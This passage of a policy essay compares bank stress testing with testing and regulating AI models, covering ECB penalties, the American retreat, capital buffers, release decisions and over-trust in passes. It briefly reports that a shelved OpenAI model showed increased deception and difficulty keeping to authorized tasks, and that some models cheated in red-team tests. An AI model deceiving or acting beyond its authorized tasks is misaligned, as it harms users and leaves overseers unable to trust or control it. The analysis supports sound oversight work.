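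The ECB penalised both banks for failing to assess their risks properly, not for having large risks. AI regulators could likewise penalise developers for missing logs or skipped scenarios, which would give them a reason to test more thoroughly. If developers had to pay whenever a test uncovered a problem, they would have a reason to test gently. The ECB's timing would be a poor model, though. It penalised Crédit Agricole more than twenty months after the bank's May 2024 deadline, and an AI developer could replace its model several times in that period.

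The pressure seems to have worked. In 2022, a quarter of banks had no practices for managing climate and environmental risks, and only 3 percent had what the ECB considered leading ones. By the end of 2024, 5 percent had none and 56 percent had leading ones. These figures make the banks look somewhat better than they are, because a bank counts as leading even if it applies the practice to only some of its loans. In May 2026, ESG News' *ECB Presses Banks To Strengthen Climate And Nature Risk Management* quoted Elderson as saying that all the banks the ECB supervises had the basic structures in place.

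The ECB called its November 2026 account of this work *From recognition to integration* (Hutchinson, 2026). According to Elderson's 2025 figures, more than 90 percent of banks considered themselves materially exposed to these risks, up from half in 2021. Integration was much less advanced, with only a third of banks explicitly including climate risk in their capital plans.

### The American retreat

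Climate testing in the United States ended before it had much effect. The Federal Reserve joined the NGFS in December 2020. In 2023 it ran a pilot in which six of the largest American banks estimated how severe storms and a change in climate policy would affect their loans. The pilot was exploratory and had no effect on capital. The results, published in May 2024, showed that the banks had struggled mainly with data and models, as in Europe.

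On January 17, 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the Federal Reserve announced that it had left the NGFS because the network's work had broadened to issues outside the Federal Reserve's legal mandate. On October 16, 2025, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators withdrew the climate risk principles they had issued for large banks two years earlier. They argued that their existing rules already required banks to manage all their important risks.

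No law required the pilot, the membership or the principles, so officials could drop them without asking Congress. The Federal Reserve has loosened the ordinary stress test but cannot simply stop running it, because the law requires it. Early AI tests will probably be exploratory and voluntary for good reasons, but the American experience suggests that such tests may not last beyond the next election unless a legislature requires them.

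### Whether climate risk should cost banks capital

Some supervisors want to go further than scrutiny. In September 2026 the NGFS published an advisory guide suggesting that central banks could demand extra capital from banks that lend above a threshold to high-emitting industries or hold many mortgages in flood-prone areas. De Meulemeester (2026), in *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks*, reports that no blanket climate buffer exists so far.

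Suppose a supervisor sets the threshold at 6 percent of lending and asks for capital equal to 5 percent of anything above it. The bank in the earlier example, with €10 billion of high-carbon loans out of €100 billion, is €4 billion over the threshold and would need €200 million more capital. In the scenario, its high-carbon loans cost an extra €120 million a year, so the buffer would cover those losses for about 20 months.

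The case for a buffer is that many banks could lose money on the same industries at once, and each bank's own capital plan is unlikely to allow for that. One objection is its possible side effects. Fuchs and colleagues cite theoretical work by Oehmke and Opp, who found that higher capital requirements for carbon-intensive loans can crowd out lending to green companies and might not reduce emissions. Polluters may also borrow from lenders the rule does not cover, as some borrowers seem to have done after the climate tests.

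Poor measurement is a more basic problem. A capital requirement based on the insensitive models in the ECB's 2022 test would have looked more precise than it was. A simple threshold on lending avoids those models but ignores differences between borrowers in the same industry. For now, a small buffer with a crude threshold seems easier to defend than a large one based on a stress test.

### What could follow for an AI model

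An AI developer has no capital to increase, but a bad result could still lead to several kinds of action, and the right one depends on what went wrong.

| What the test found | Possible response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards miss too many attacks | Stronger safeguards | The model may refuse more legitimate requests |
| A skill is useful to a few professions and dangerous elsewhere | Narrower access | Criminals can steal an approved user's account |
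| Staff could not cope with problems at full scale | Staged release | One severe case can occur at any stage |
| Nobody can explain a failure | Delay | Waiting helps only if someone investigates |
| Nobody can contain the likely harm | Refusal to release | A competitor may release a similar model |

In the earlier example of a deployment under attack, 80 of 200 harmful actions a day got through, and staff could handle only 25. The developer could close this gap by catching 88 percent of harmful actions instead of 60, by raising its response capacity from 25 to 80 a day, or by cutting the deployment from 10 million tasks a day to 3 million. A regulator could state the size of the gap and let the developer choose how to close it, much as a bank with too little capital can sell shares or shrink its lending.

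Limiting the deployment works only if it reduces the number of attackers as well as other users. If 3 million tasks include the same 200 harmful ones, because attackers are the most eager to get access, the staff still face 80 cases a day. A developer that plans a staged release therefore has to choose its early users rather than admit whoever signs up first.

OpenAI has already held back a model because of its own tests. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported increased deception and difficulty keeping to authorized tasks.

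This is good evidence that a developer's own test can have costly consequences, because OpenAI gave up a planned product in a very competitive market. The company also said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. Without a score for the shelved model, we cannot tell how much of this result came from the decision to wait.

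But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and decided what to do about the result. Another developer could have seen the same result and released the model, and no authority in the United States could have stopped it. A company that withholds a model from the public can also still use it internally.

### Giving a government the power to say no

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to make some of these decisions compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law to that end. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

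The power to block training goes further than anything in a bank stress test, where the supervisor restricts what a bank pays out but seldom stops it from lending. It addresses a problem banks don't have, since a model can do harm inside the company before release. But it would be hard to use well, because a regulator would have to judge a model that does not exist yet.

The waiting period is easier to enforce, but its value depends on what happens during it. Outside evaluators could do a lot in 90 days if they had access from the start. Merely observing the model for that long would reveal much less, since Anthropic's filter outage went unnoticed for eleven months.

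David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable because large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new company can't, and a compulsory wait hurts Anthropic less if its competitors must wait too. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Elon Musk, had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which could reflect either honest concern or self-interest.

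The Federal Reserve spares small banks the burden of its stress test by applying it only to banks with at least $100 billion in assets. A waiting period that covered only much stronger models would likewise fall mainly on the few companies able to build them. Capture would be a greater danger in the design of the tests. If the leading developers wrote the scenarios and set the pass mark, they could choose a standard that their own models already met and a newcomer's did not. The objection is therefore a strong reason to have an outside party choose the scenarios, but a weaker reason to have no law.

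### What would take the place of the rescue money

A government also has to be willing to use such a power. Judge attributes the rigor of the 2009 test largely to public money. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to add capital to any bank that failed to raise enough from investors.

Europe's experience a year later supports this. In July 2010, European supervisors tested 91 banks without a common rescue fund to match the American one. They found only seven banks short of capital, by a total of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but that November the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of the country's banks.

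Money would help less with harm from AI. A fund could compensate a company whose files an agent deleted, but it could not stop an epidemic. Help for harm that can't be reversed has to be ready before the harm occurs.

Before release, the nearest equivalent to the Treasury's money may be the previous model. If a hospital already runs on an older version that works, a regulator can hold back the new one and the hospital loses only an improvement. Regulators in 2009 had a much harder problem, because people already depended on the banks being tested. This is a strong argument for testing AI models before release, since switching off a model that thousands of hospitals and companies depend on could itself do serious damage.

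The older model is a good fallback only if developers keep it running and customers can return to it quickly. A regulator could require both and check them with a drill in which a few customers switch back for a day. For other emergencies, governments could pay in advance for engineers who repair essential software, or for backup systems that use a different model. This spending would make it somewhat safer for officials to learn of a bad result, as public money did in 2009.

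After a bad result, officials might hesitate to block a developer's main product because a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centers might fail without it, or because they fear falling behind China. A government could reduce this pressure by deciding the consequences of each result before the test, when nobody yet knows which company will do badly.

### When a model passes

A good result can also do harm if people trust it too much. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European stress test with a capital ratio above 10 percent, and by October it needed a government rescue. The test assessed whether losses would use up the banks' capital, but Dexia's immediate problem was that other lenders stopped renewing the short-term loans it relied on.

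Invented numbers can illustrate the risk of trusting an AI test. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models tested are dangerous, and that the test catches 70 of them but wrongly fails 5 percent of the safe ones. Then 30 dangerous models and 855 safe ones pass, so the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 10 percent before the test to 3.4 percent after a pass. But if reassured customers give the model three times as many permissions as they otherwise would, and harm rises in proportion, they lose the whole benefit of the test.

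The result is worse if the developer chose scenarios it knew its model could handle. If the test caught only 20 of the 100 dangerous models, a model that passed would still have an 8.6 percent chance of being dangerous. Customers would cancel the benefit if they increased its permissions by only a fifth.

An evaluator can reduce this danger by reporting the conditions a deployment withstood instead of a pass. "Staff could handle a month of attacks at five times the usual rate, with agents unable to delete files" is more useful to a hospital than a certificate, because the hospital can see that it needs another test before letting its agents delete anything. The result should also lapse when the developer changes the tools, permissions or safeguards, and after a fixed number of months even if nothing has changed, since attackers will have better models by then.
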